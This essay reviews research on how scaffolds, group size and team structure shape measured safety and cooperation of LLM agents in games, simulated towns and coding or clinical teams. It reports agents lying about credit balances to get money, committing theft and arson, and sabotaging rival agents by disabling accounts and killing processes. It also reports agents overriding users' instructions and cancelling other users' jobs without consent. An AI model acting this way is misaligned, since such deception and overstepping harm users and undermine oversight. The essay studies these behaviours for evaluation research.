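Averages can also hide the effects of scaffolds. In Gringras's study, the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores, but one scaffold, map-reduce, moved two models' scores in opposite directions on the same sycophancy questions. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls of the model and merges the answers. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points, a difference of 35.6 points between the two changes. The average change across the two models was a rise of only 1 point.

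They are also only two of the 96 combinations of six models, four benchmarks and four conditions (three scaffolds and no scaffold).

A share of variance is a poor guide to how much harm a scaffold does. Across all models and benchmarks, map-reduce lowered safety scores by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure in every 14 answers. The other two scaffolds lowered them by 0.8 points each. Most of the variation among individual answers comes from other sources, such as how hard each question is. Suppose 70% of all answers pass. The variance of a single pass-or-fail answer is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance among the four average shifts (0 with no scaffold, then −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 points) is about 0.0009. That is only 0.4% of the total, even though most operators would want to know about one extra failure in 14 answers.

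Gringras traced the map-reduce effect largely to a change in the prompt. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice, and the splitting step tended to drop the answer options, so the separate calls answered open-ended questions. Of 150 questions that entered this step, 75 had answer options. After the split, at most five of the calls at any given position (first, second and so on) still had them. Asking the same questions in open-ended rather than multiple-choice form changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points, although the two forms also needed different scoring methods.

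A similar scaffold could distort results on a social dilemma even more. If it split the description of a repeated game across model calls, one call might include the payoffs and another the partner's past moves, and neither would have enough information to determine whether cooperating was worthwhile. The final score would then be a poor measure of how the model weighs its own interests against the group's.

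The reliability of 0.251 that Gringras estimated for a single combined safety score is easier to interpret with a formula. In its usual form, the coefficient is

*G* = *V* / (*V* + *E*)

where *V* is the variance that comes from lasting differences between models, and *E* is the variance that comes from the choice of test conditions. The estimate means that about a quarter of the variance in the models' scores reflects lasting differences between them. Put another way, if someone scored the same models again on a different but comparable set of tests, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of about 0.25.

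The confidence interval runs from 0, where the combined score would be useless for ranking models, to 0.879, where the ranking would mostly hold up. The study can't rule out either, probably because it had only six models. The score also combines four different traits. A model might be consistently unbiased and consistently sycophantic, and we can infer little about either trait from the reliability of the combined score.

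The study is good evidence that the same scaffold can raise one model's score and lower another's, so a tester can't assume a score will carry over. But none of its benchmarks measured cooperation. To learn how far cooperation scores carry over, researchers would need to test several models on the same social dilemma in several scaffolds.

### From games to shared work

Kumar and colleagues tested 41 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, to see whether behavior in games predicts how well a team of agents works. In the games, ten agents running the same model formed two groups of five. Four of the six games are familiar social dilemmas, such as taking from a common pool or paying to avert a disaster. The other two test coordination more than selfishness, because a player who holds back while everyone else contributes ends up with less.

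The same models then wrote scientific reports. One team of two or three agents prepared a dataset, a second built a predictive model, a third evaluated it and a fourth wrote the report. The four teams shared a budget of $0.50 to $10, and the project failed if the money ran out before the report was complete. GPT-5.4 mini graded the reports from 17,388 runs for accuracy, quality and completeness.

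The table shows how much a report's grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs when game behavior differs by one standard deviation.

| Behavior in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the lowest effort limits everyone's payoff | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Paying more to avert a shared disaster | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Giving more to the group's pool | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
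| Taking more from a common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Taking more when others can punish it | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Drawing more units for team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

The researchers' interval excludes zero for all of these figures except +0.043. They controlled for the models' size, their scores in following instructions, general knowledge and mathematics, and whether they were reasoning models, as well as for the task, team size and budget. Game behavior therefore seems to carry some information that ordinary capability tests don't measure. The largest effect on accuracy, 0.065, is a quarter of the average accuracy grade, which was only about 0.26.

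It is less clear that the information concerns cooperation. Kumar and colleagues say that cooperative models write better reports, but the table only partly supports this. Models that took less from the common pool wrote more accurate reports, but those reports got lower grades for quality. Models that gave more to their group's pool wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

The result for team production is especially hard to interpret. The paper interprets it as a benefit of conserving shared resources, but in that game a member who draws nothing brings the team's output to zero, and then all ten players lose the reward. If all ten draw the same amount, they succeed only if each draws at least 6 units, and each player loses a point for every unit they draw. Drawing more is therefore cooperative up to 6 units and wasteful beyond that, and a single coefficient can't separate the two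 effects.

The figures of +0.651 and −0.520 should be read together. They come from two versions of almost the same game, in which a model presumably behaves much the same, so the regression can't easily separate their effects. A model one standard deviation higher on both would have an expected quality grade about 0.13 higher. When the researchers estimated game behavior separately, without using the report grades, the two figures shrank to +0.418 and −0.261, but their sum hardly changed.

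The regression uses 3,473 combinations of model and test condition, about 85 per model, but each model has only one set of game scores. For questions about game behavior, the sample is therefore closer to 41 models than to 3,473 combinations. The equation, as Kumar and colleagues write it, has no term for other factors that make one model's reports resemble each other, so the reported intervals are probably too narrow. They describe the link as a predictive association, not a causal one.

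One part of the study tests cause and effect by asking some agents to think about what the other players believed and intended. In the games, this moved behavior toward the group's best outcome by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the report-writing teams, a similar prompt raised completeness by 0.023 but had no detectable effect on accuracy or quality. At least for this prompt, making agents more cooperative in games did little to improve their reports.

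The main limit is that the grades measure the quality of a report rather than cooperation, so a team could waste the shared budget and still score well by writing an accurate report. The closest thing to a direct measure of cooperation was an analysis of how teammates talked to one another. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant link between a model's cooperation in the games and how often its agents used cooperative or self-interested language at work. A better measure might be how much of the budget the early teams left for the later ones.

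The games could still be useful for screening. One round of all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single report-writing run, and about 20 simulations gave a stable estimate of a model's behavior. A developer choosing among 41 models might reasonably use the games to make a shortlist, even if they don't measure a single trait called cooperation.

Games are a weak guide to people's conduct as well. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007), the economists Steven Levitt and John List argued that people may act more generously in a laboratory because they know that researchers are watching, and that stakes, context and the choice of participants matter too. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez compared people's choices in games with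 the same people's behavior in the field and their own reports of past behavior, and found that the games explained both poorly. Games may predict language models' behavior better or worse than they predict people's, but models are easier to study because a researcher can run the same model thousands of times in both settings.

### From one agent to a crowd

A cooperation score may also fail to carry over to a larger group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three small commercial models write strategies for repeated social dilemmas, first in words and then in code. They requested strategies that served the group in half of the prompts and selfish ones in the other half. The programs then played without further calls to a model, which made groups of up to 256 players practical. The experiment therefore measured the plans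 a model writes in advance, not how it reacts during a game.

The researchers first ran each program through every possible history of a seven-round game with three opponents. In the Public Goods Game, the group-minded programs written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cooperated in 39% of these situations, compared with 68% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 67% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But when the programs played each other, Gemini's groups held up best as the share of selfish programs grew, because even its selfish programs often cooperated until the last round.

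The weighting in the test of individual programs had obscured this. The number of possible histories quadruples each round, so the seventh round makes up 75% of the situations tested. In that round, Gemini's selfish programs were slightly more likely than the others to defect.

Gemini did much worse in larger groups that shared a renewable resource. With four players, its programs did well in every mix of group-minded and selfish strategies. With 64 players, even a group of entirely group-minded programs earned only about half of what it could have.

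Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to be group-minded or selfish. Users tended to copy others who had earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the results depended heavily on group size. The welfare figures run from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
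|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Shared disaster risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Renewable resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Part of the effect of group size comes from the rules rather than the models. In the Public Goods Game, the software doubled all contributions and divided them equally, so a contributor got back half of each contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64.

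Small groups also make it more likely that group-minded users end up together by chance. If half of all users are group-minded, a group-minded user in a group of four has a 1 in 8 chance that the other three are too. In a group of 64, that chance is practically zero. Groups made up entirely of group-minded users do well, and other users copy them.

The researchers present these results as a sign of risk, not a forecast, since real users have other reasons for choosing a product. The models' weights never changed in this simulation, but welfare still collapsed in the larger groups because more users asked for selfish strategies. Testing each model with a single instruction would not have revealed this effect.

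Inferring how individual agents behave from a group's average is also risky. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with nine open-weight models. Hundreds of players in a network each played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors. The models differed widely in how much they cooperated, so the researchers continued with a Llama 4 model, whose average was closest to the human one.

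In a network where everyone had four neighbors, people cooperated 37% of the time on average and the agents 29%. In both groups, cooperation fell early and then leveled off. But individual cooperation rates varied far more among people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 among agents.

In an irregular network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbors, the agents' standard deviation rose to 15 points, close to the humans' 16. All the agents ran the same model, so the differences between them had to come from their situations or from chance. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues reshuffled the links every round, the agents' standard deviation fell to 9 points, while the humans' was 21. Much of the variation among agents therefore seems to have come from keeping the same neighbors throughout.

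The researchers also replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random. In the fixed networks, this brought fluctuations in group cooperation closer to the human pattern. But the agents still responded differently than people did to their neighbors' choices in the previous round.

Two groups that each cooperate 40% of the time could respond differently to a change in membership. In the first, four members in ten always cooperate and the rest never do. In the second, everyone cooperates more when their neighbors do. Adding a few members who never cooperate would barely affect the original members of the first group, but it could start a decline in cooperation in the second.

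## Simulated societies that run for days

Unlike an agent in a repeated game, which makes one kind of decision over and over, an agent in a simulated society has to find food, remember whom it met and decide what to do next, sometimes for weeks. Researchers therefore have to build an elaborate scaffold before they can study such societies.

### What the early societies needed

The best-known early example is Smallville, a cartoon town in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) where 25 agents running ChatGPT lived for two simulated days. An agent's experiences soon outgrew the context window, so the scaffold stored them all and, for each decision, retrieved those that scored highest for relevance, recency and importance. A reflection step turned memories into broader conclusions, such as what a neighbor would like for a birthday, and a planning step drew up the day's schedule.

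The researchers then interviewed the agents with some of these supports switched off, and 100 people ranked the answers by how believable they were. On a scale borrowed from video-game rankings, the full scaffold scored 29.89. The score fell to 26.88 without reflection, 25.64 without reflection or planning, and 21.21 without any of the stored material.

This test provides little evidence about cooperation. Every agent ran for two days with the full scaffold and lost parts of it only for the interview, because separate runs would have diverged too far to compare. Park and colleagues noticed one cooperative tendency, which they attribute to the model's training in following instructions. An agent named Isabella, which was planning a Valentine's Day party, rarely turned down a suggestion, even one that didn't match Isabella's assigned interests.

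*Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera, describes much larger societies in the video game Minecraft. Altera's scaffold ran ten modules in parallel, including ones for memory, speech, goals and social awareness. Such modules can contradict each other. One might promise a neighbor a pickaxe while another sends the agent off exploring, and the neighbor then tries to mine without the tool. Altera added a controller that makes each major decision and passes it to the other modules. If an agent has no such controller, an observer could easily mistake its poor internal coordination for dishonesty.

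Unlike the Smallville researchers, Altera reran its societies with modules removed. Groups of 30 agents with identical personalities normally settled into lasting roles, such as farmer or guard. Without the social-awareness module, their roles were much alike and kept changing.

Another of Altera's tests comes closer to a social dilemma. Twenty-five agents owed 20% of their possessions to a community chest and voted halfway through on changing the tax law, while three other agents lobbied for or against taxes. With the full scaffold, payments moved the way the lobbyists wanted, falling in one run from 20% to 9% after a tax cut. When Altera kept only memory, the controller and basic skills, payments rose after the vote whichever side had lobbied. The scaffold clearly affected how agents treated a shared fund, but Altera removed several modules at once, so it's unclear which one mattered.

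### Five towns with different models

Akkil and colleagues built Emergence World, a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. They ran five copies of it for 15 days each. Every copy had ten agents with the same ten roles, rules, starting resources and memory systems. Four copies each ran a single model. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents.

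Agents constantly lose energy and die if they run out. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by pitching their achievements to other agents and winning votes. Agents can propose laws, which pass with 70% support, and can vote to remove one another.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes on proposals | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332, with 98% in favor | 18 |
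| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favor | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | Few | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most, about 55% in favor | 12 |

News coverage attributed these outcomes to the models. Fortune (2026) described each single-model town as governed by a different AI and contrasted Claude's stable democracy with Grok's crimes and extinction. The researchers' paper defines a crime as a successful punch, theft or arson, though Gizmodo complained that the experiment didn't seem to define one.

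The totals are still misleading, because dead agents commit no crimes. The ten Gemini agents lived for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, and committed 4.6 crimes per agent per day. The Grok agents lived for at most about 40 agent-days in total, so they committed at least 4.6 crimes per agent per day. The two towns therefore had about the same crime rate while their agents were alive, though only the Grok town collapsed.

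The voting figures need a similar correction. The Claude agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal. A proposal passed automatically once six agents had joined its proposer, so about three of the ten typically never voted. If opponents were slower to vote than supporters, the 98% figure overstates how much the agents agreed. Still, the agents had instructions not to vote for everything, and Akkil and colleagues reasonably call the pattern a rubber stamp.

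### Deception in the town without crime

The Claude agents' lies were mostly about money. An agent would announce that it had no credits left and would soon shut down, then ask several others for one credit each. The ledger showed that it still had credits. This resembles a social dilemma, because everyone benefits if agents help those in real need, but each agent gains by faking need, and if enough of them do so, giving stops making sense.

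The crime count did not include these lies because agents told them in ordinary speech. Akkil and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to search all 70,489 logged actions for deception, then checked what it flagged against the ledger and other records. The check was necessary because only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town were confirmed, and some of the false alarms were truthful reports of another agent's theft or arson.

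The count of 18 verified deceptions for Claude excludes 11 flags for false claims that agents spread as part of declared experiments on one another. All 29 flags come from only about six episodes, because a plea to five agents counts five times. The Claude agents also had far more time to deceive than the Grok agents did. Their rate was 0.12 verified deceptions per agent-day, compared with at least 0.10 in the Grok town.

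Gemini's rate was only 0.03, though eight more flags in its town concerned claims that no record could confirm or refute. Lies about credit balances are the easiest to verify, so the audit was best at catching the kind of lie that Claude agents told. It is therefore doubtful that Claude was the most deceptive model, but its town was less honest than one would conclude from its crime record.

### The same model in different company

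The towns shared one scaffold, so the differences between them seem to come from the models, but the other agents in a town also seem to matter. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in a town of their own and in 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained them.

The comparison isn't quite like for like, since the mixed town had Grok agents in only three of the ten roles. Retaliation might also explain part of the drop. The Grok town's first recorded fight began when one agent punched another, which hit back within the same minute. Suppose each crime provokes *r* further crimes on average. One unprovoked crime then leads to a total of

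1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

crimes. With *r* = 0.9 the total is ten, and with *r* = 0 it is one. Grok agents could therefore start fights equally often in both towns and still commit ten times as many crimes where their neighbors fight back.

The breakdown by agent counts against this explanation. Two Gemini agents in the mixed town, Flora and Mira, committed about 160 violations against other agents, in addition to 53 arsons. If they had chosen their victims evenly, about 54 of those violations would have targeted the three Grok agents. Yet the Grok agents committed only 10 violations between them. Either Flora and Mira mostly attacked other agents, or the Grok agents held back even when provoked.

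Some of the other evidence for the influence of neighbors is weaker. Akkil and colleagues emphasize that crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then leveled off, unlike in any single-model town, perhaps because the agents developed some restraint. Their blog post gives a simpler reason, that seven of the ten agents had died. The post also reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237.

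The researchers also say that violation rates follow the model and not the role. But Flora and Anchor, two Gemini agents in the same town, had rates of 7.8% and 0.6%. Anchor's role description even included an instruction to stir up productive conflict, so the role doesn't predict the difference either. Chance events early in the run may have mattered more than the model or the role.

The Claude agents committed no crimes in the all-Claude town but three violations in the mixed town, all by an agent named Kade. These counts alone are weak evidence of a difference between the towns, because an agent with Kade's rate of three violations in 4,122 actions would have a 26% chance of committing none in the 1,826 actions that Kade's counterpart took in the all-Claude town.

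According to the log, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Akkil and colleagues present this as a safe agent learning unsafe norms from its neighbors. But Kade could equally have been punishing an arsonist, as the same model might have done in any town that had one. The Claude town had no arson, so that run could not test this explanation.

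The episode supports using long runs, because it happened on day 10, but much of the rest appeared far sooner. On the first day, the automated classifier flagged 51 actions in the Grok town, 14 in the Gemini town and none in the Claude town.

### Whether one scaffold suits every model

These results support the view of Akkil and colleagues that models should be tested alongside other agents. But the researchers varied only the model and the population, so the experiment can't show how much the memory systems, tools or reminders contributed to any outcome.

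The scaffold may also have suited some models better than others. To stay alive, an agent had to produce something to show as evidence, pitch it at the right landmark, win votes, go home and recharge. Each step required a tool call, many tools worked only in certain places, and the software discarded anything an agent wrote outside a tool call. An agent that was willing to cooperate could still die because it was bad at this routine.

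This may be what happened to the GPT-5-mini agents. According to the blog post, they failed to take the actions they needed to survive. They also cast no votes and, as a group, regularly used only 21% of the tools. We therefore can't conclude from their two crimes that the model is peaceful, or from their deaths that it is uncooperative. Grok may also have been handicapped, since the researchers ran a version that doesn't reason before answering. Altera had met the same problem in Minecraft. Its agents made good progress with GPT-4o, but *Project Sid* reports that older models could not do as well in the same scaffold.

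A simple control can show whether survival is possible. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 on a grid where they needed water to live. A scripted agent that navigated perfectly survived all 300 steps. In the runs reported in detail, only three of the 25 model-driven agents survived the easiest condition, and none survived the two harder ones. For Emergence World, a more useful control would test each model with a single agent living alone in the town, with enough credits to live on. If that agent died, a failure to cooperate couldn't be the reason, because there would be nobody to rob or help.

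The scaffold also included temptations to do harm. The prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways an agent could restore its "Influence", one of its four needs, then added that physical violence is criminal. Agents needed credits to live and started with three, while the theft tool could take up to ten. The arson tool's description called arson an extreme crime, to be used only "if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

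Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create moral dilemmas. But one model may read a tool description that mentions revenge as a warning, while another reads it as an instruction to act out. The crime figures therefore partly measure how a model interprets a role-playing prompt with mixed messages. An agent that burns down a library in this town might not damage anything in an office where the tool descriptions don't mention revenge.

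Even the shared scaffold was identical only at the start, because agents wrote memories, laws and entries in a section called their "soul", and much of this text went back into their prompts. By the second week, the Claude and Gemini agents were reading very different accounts of their towns. Researchers could separate the influence of the model from that of the accumulated text by swapping the records, for example by starting Gemini agents with the Claude town's history from day 10. If crime stayed low, much of the peace would be due to the text.

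### Changing the supports and keeping the model

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, reverses the design of Emergence World by varying the supports and keeping the model the same. All its agents ran a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Twenty agents started on a grid with scarce food. They could give energy to others or take it from them, have offspring, and leave written notes for any agent that came by. The researchers ran each condition five times, ending each run when the population died out or after 3,000 steps.

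| Condition | Steps the population lasted, on average |
|---|---|
| Standard: agents see the current step and a short note to themselves | 1,671 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 |
| Agents can write shared notes but not read them | 2,251 |
| Prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 |
| Prompt urges creativity | 108 |

When agents could see 20 past steps instead of one, their population survived less than half as long. Longer records also did harm in Liu and colleagues' games by preserving old defections, but the cause here is probably different, since altruistic acts such as sharing energy stayed common. The simulation's researchers suspect that the extra text made it harder for agents to decide well, but they didn't test this directly.

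Hiding the shared notes had the clearest effect on cooperation. Altruism fell to its lowest level in any condition and aggression rose to its highest, although it remained rare. Yet these populations lasted longest, so survival is a poor measure of cooperation here, as it is in Emergence World. If an operator cut agents off from a shared document to simplify their prompts, the system might run longer even though its agents helped each other less.

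Removing the agents' personality scores did not have a similar effect, and altruism stayed high. But in Hishiki and colleagues' moving population, removing personalities greatly weakened the effect of memory. The measured level of altruism in *TerraLingua* also depends on the judgment of the Claude models that read the logs and labeled what the agents did.

Ng and colleagues varied a part of the scaffold that supports an agent's identity. Each agent had a fixed profile of its values and moral limits and a second copy that it could edit. The scaffold let an agent reconsider the editable copy whenever the importance scores of its new memories added up to a set threshold. Within 40 steps, five of the 25 agents revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, two at 80, and one at 150. At the two lower thresholds, agents with ruthless profiles added two limits that protected others, and at the highest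 they added none.

These runs show that an engineer's choice of threshold can affect how often agents rewrite their stated values. With one run per threshold and eight revisions in total, they can't show that more reflection makes agents kinder. The new values also may not change what an agent does. In an earlier set of runs, an agent named Hale revised its profile five times without completing a trade.

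## Agent teams on realistic tasks and agents in deployment

Agents in the simulated towns had to stay alive, but companies are more likely to give agents office work, such as writing software together or booking appointments. In such work, an agent can let its group down without being selfish, for instance by doing its own part well but leaving a fault it has noticed for someone else to deal with.

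### One agent or nine

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. In the main task, the agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each finished program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal.

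The agents had two goals: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program can meet both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Discharging all 100 patients costs $50,000, and each treatment adds $3,500, so a budget of $100,000 pays for 14 treatments, enough for half of the 28 sepsis cases. Catching 27 cases, as the first goal requires, would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents' safety score was the share of sepsis cases that their program caught.

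In the plain team, a manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message each other. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. The table shows how many points higher each alternative scored than the plain team. The last column gives the same comparison for a second task, writing a program that recommends news articles.

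| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with lead and safety document | Single agent, news task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +54.2 | +78.9 | +84.2 | +3.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +15.9 | +23.1 | +29.0 | +16.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | −2.8 | +37.6 | +36.1 | +12.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +15.9 | +19.1 | +13.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +6.3 | −0.6 | +10.9 | +14.6 |

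Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, lost the most by working in a plain team on the sepsis task. Since no score can exceed 100%, its plain teams must have caught less than 16% of sepsis cases on average, and its single agents at most about 75%, which is still well below the 95% goal.

Adding a lead and a document raised the score of Sonnet 4.6's teams by 19 points, so both the plain team and the single agent had plenty of room to improve. The small gap for this model therefore isn't evidence that its teams were safe.

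### Who checks the whole program

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. A coder that tests only its own module never sees the assembled program send sick patients home, and one that does see it may decide that fixing it is outside its assignment.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the transcripts for such behavior. In the plain sepsis teams, at least one agent noticed harm to patients in about 27% of runs on average. Nine agents acting independently would produce that figure if each had only a 3.4% chance of noticing.

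Staying within an assignment is often sensible, because agents that rewrote each other's files uninvited would cause other problems. These agents also had no competing interests, so a cooperation test that looks for selfish choices might not have detected a problem.

Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than plain teams. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they observed these three behaviors rather than assigning them. The model that labeled the transcripts also had access to each run's final result, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

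The manager makes one of the eight coders the safety lead, who is responsible for the safety of the whole program and can edit any file. One agent therefore has both a reason to test the assembled program and the authority to repair it. The safety document sets out the requirements for the whole system before the manager divides the work. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. The researchers infer that it made coders more cautious within their own modules, which would explain why using it alongside the safety lead helped four of the five models.

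Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program didn't close the gap. Peer review didn't either, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. This may be because each review covered one coder's work, so a reviewer could approve a reasonable module while the assembled program still missed patients.

Group chat recovered most of the gap for Mythos Preview, less than half for Opus 4.7 and none for Opus 4.6. An operator who tested chat only with Mythos Preview could easily conclude that it works in general.

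Part of the pattern reversed on the news task, where agents had to recommend articles that would attract many views while avoiding misinformation, which was common among the most popular articles. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap between single agents and plain teams. A lead and a document together closed about two-thirds of the average gap, but diffusion of responsibility explained only 16% of the gap, and that share wasn't statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility may therefore not apply to every team, even though it explains the sepsis results well.

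In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Another model rated the proposals from teams running Opus 4.1 as less ethical than those from a single agent. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ratings above the single agent's.

### One agent for each user

All the agents in those teams worked toward the same goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent its own user, and the users' requests competed for a shared resource, which is closer to a social dilemma. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users, in 77 scenarios across four settings.

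The table gives scores for three of the settings as percentages of the best possible result. The agents in these teams could message each other.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers share limited time for testing code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Urgent patients need places in a full clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

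In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honored this request about twice as often as teams did.

The coordinator has two advantages: it has no rivals, and it sees every request in one place. But missing information can't explain the whole gap. In clinic scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams often failed to book an urgent patient in time. In 57% of those failures, the agent handling the case had all the relevant facts by its last action.

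In larger teams sharing the computing budget, a higher share of agents also did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four did something, but only 10% did in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6-sol, the active share dropped from 82% to 25%. When agents couldn't communicate, the whole team achieved only 7% of the best result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

Being unable to message each other hurt teams less in the clinic, where agents could still read shared patient notes. Opus 5 teams even did better there without messaging, at 81% compared with 69.5% with it.

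Some behavior is hard to classify as cooperative or selfish. In the budget setting, agents running the GPT and Qwen models canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. A test would need to measure both total value and interference to account for this benefit and for the users whose jobs were canceled or shrunk.

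Paliskara and colleagues also found that the best remedy depended on the setting. In the budget setting, a team lead instructed to prioritize valuable jobs helped teams of four and eight users outperform the coordinator. In the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The coordinator didn't have those instructions, so this doesn't show that a team would do better if both had them.

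For group meals and trips, allowing only a lead to complete the order helped no more than running the scenario again. The software that delivered messages caused some of the failures. A teammate almost always sent the special request to the agent completing the order, but it reached that agent's context before checkout in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honored the request in 73% of reruns of cases that had failed, compared with 45.5% in plain reruns.

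Late delivery is only part of the explanation, since agents that had the request in context still honored it only 56% to 68% of the time. But someone who saw only the finished order might blame the model for ignoring a message it never received.

The scaffold caused a different problem for GPT-5.6-terra. In the clinic, it retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row, so a temporary failure by the model became permanent. Without messaging, it retired at least one agent in 118 of 120 runs, and in some of those runs patients' later calls went unanswered.

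### One scaffold and several models

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that kept the scaffold fixed and changed the model. In one, three copies of a Claude model worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their instructions conflicted because each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. The researchers ran this experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

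Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes and disguised their own code as a rival's. Yet in 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, all three agents agreed to a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked out the others or never settled.

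With 120 runs, a rate of 98% has a standard error of only about 1.3 percentage points, so chance can't explain such a large difference. But every run used the same basic conflict, so the result is weaker evidence about whether Mythos 5 would make peace in other situations.

The truce rate also doesn't measure how the agents reached a truce. In some runs with Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others before reversing course and agreeing to a truce. In several others, the agents held a performance contest between the three languages, and those whose languages lost gave up on their users' instructions. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor its own language. The agents settled their conflict, but the users who had asked for the losing languages might not consider this good cooperation.

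The scaffold made some of these outcomes possible by giving agents administrative control of the shared machine, which let them lock each other out. If an operator removed that permission, no model could settle the conflict this way. Mythos 5 might still reach more truces than the older models, but the rates would probably change.

In another experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Anthropic varied the model and tried three team prompts. The first told agents to form teams, the second specified what kinds of teams to form, and the third put one agent in charge as CEO. The prompts made little difference, and the games were bad under all three.

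The models differed much more. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 requests to add code to the shared project and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because their agents avoided working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files. Judged by acceptance rate alone, agents that avoided each other's files would have looked as cooperative as agents that worked together.

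### Why the two kinds of experiment seem to disagree

Appointing a safety lead greatly improved the sepsis teams, while reorganizing the game-building swarms achieved little. One likely reason is that the game-building prompts never gave one agent both responsibility for checking the whole product and authority to fix it. The CEO prompt specified who would hand out assignments, but the plain sepsis team performed badly even with a manager who did that.

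Improvement is also hard to detect when every game is bad. Anthropic's charts of accepted changes and shared files average the three prompts, so they can't show whether one prompt helped a particular model.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that organization mattered more than the model in one task and less in another. In the sepsis task, the choice of model explained about 5% of the variation in safety scores, and the way the agents were organized explained another 16%. In the news task, the model explained 24% and the organization another 6%. These shares would also change with a wider range of models or a weaker set of interventions.

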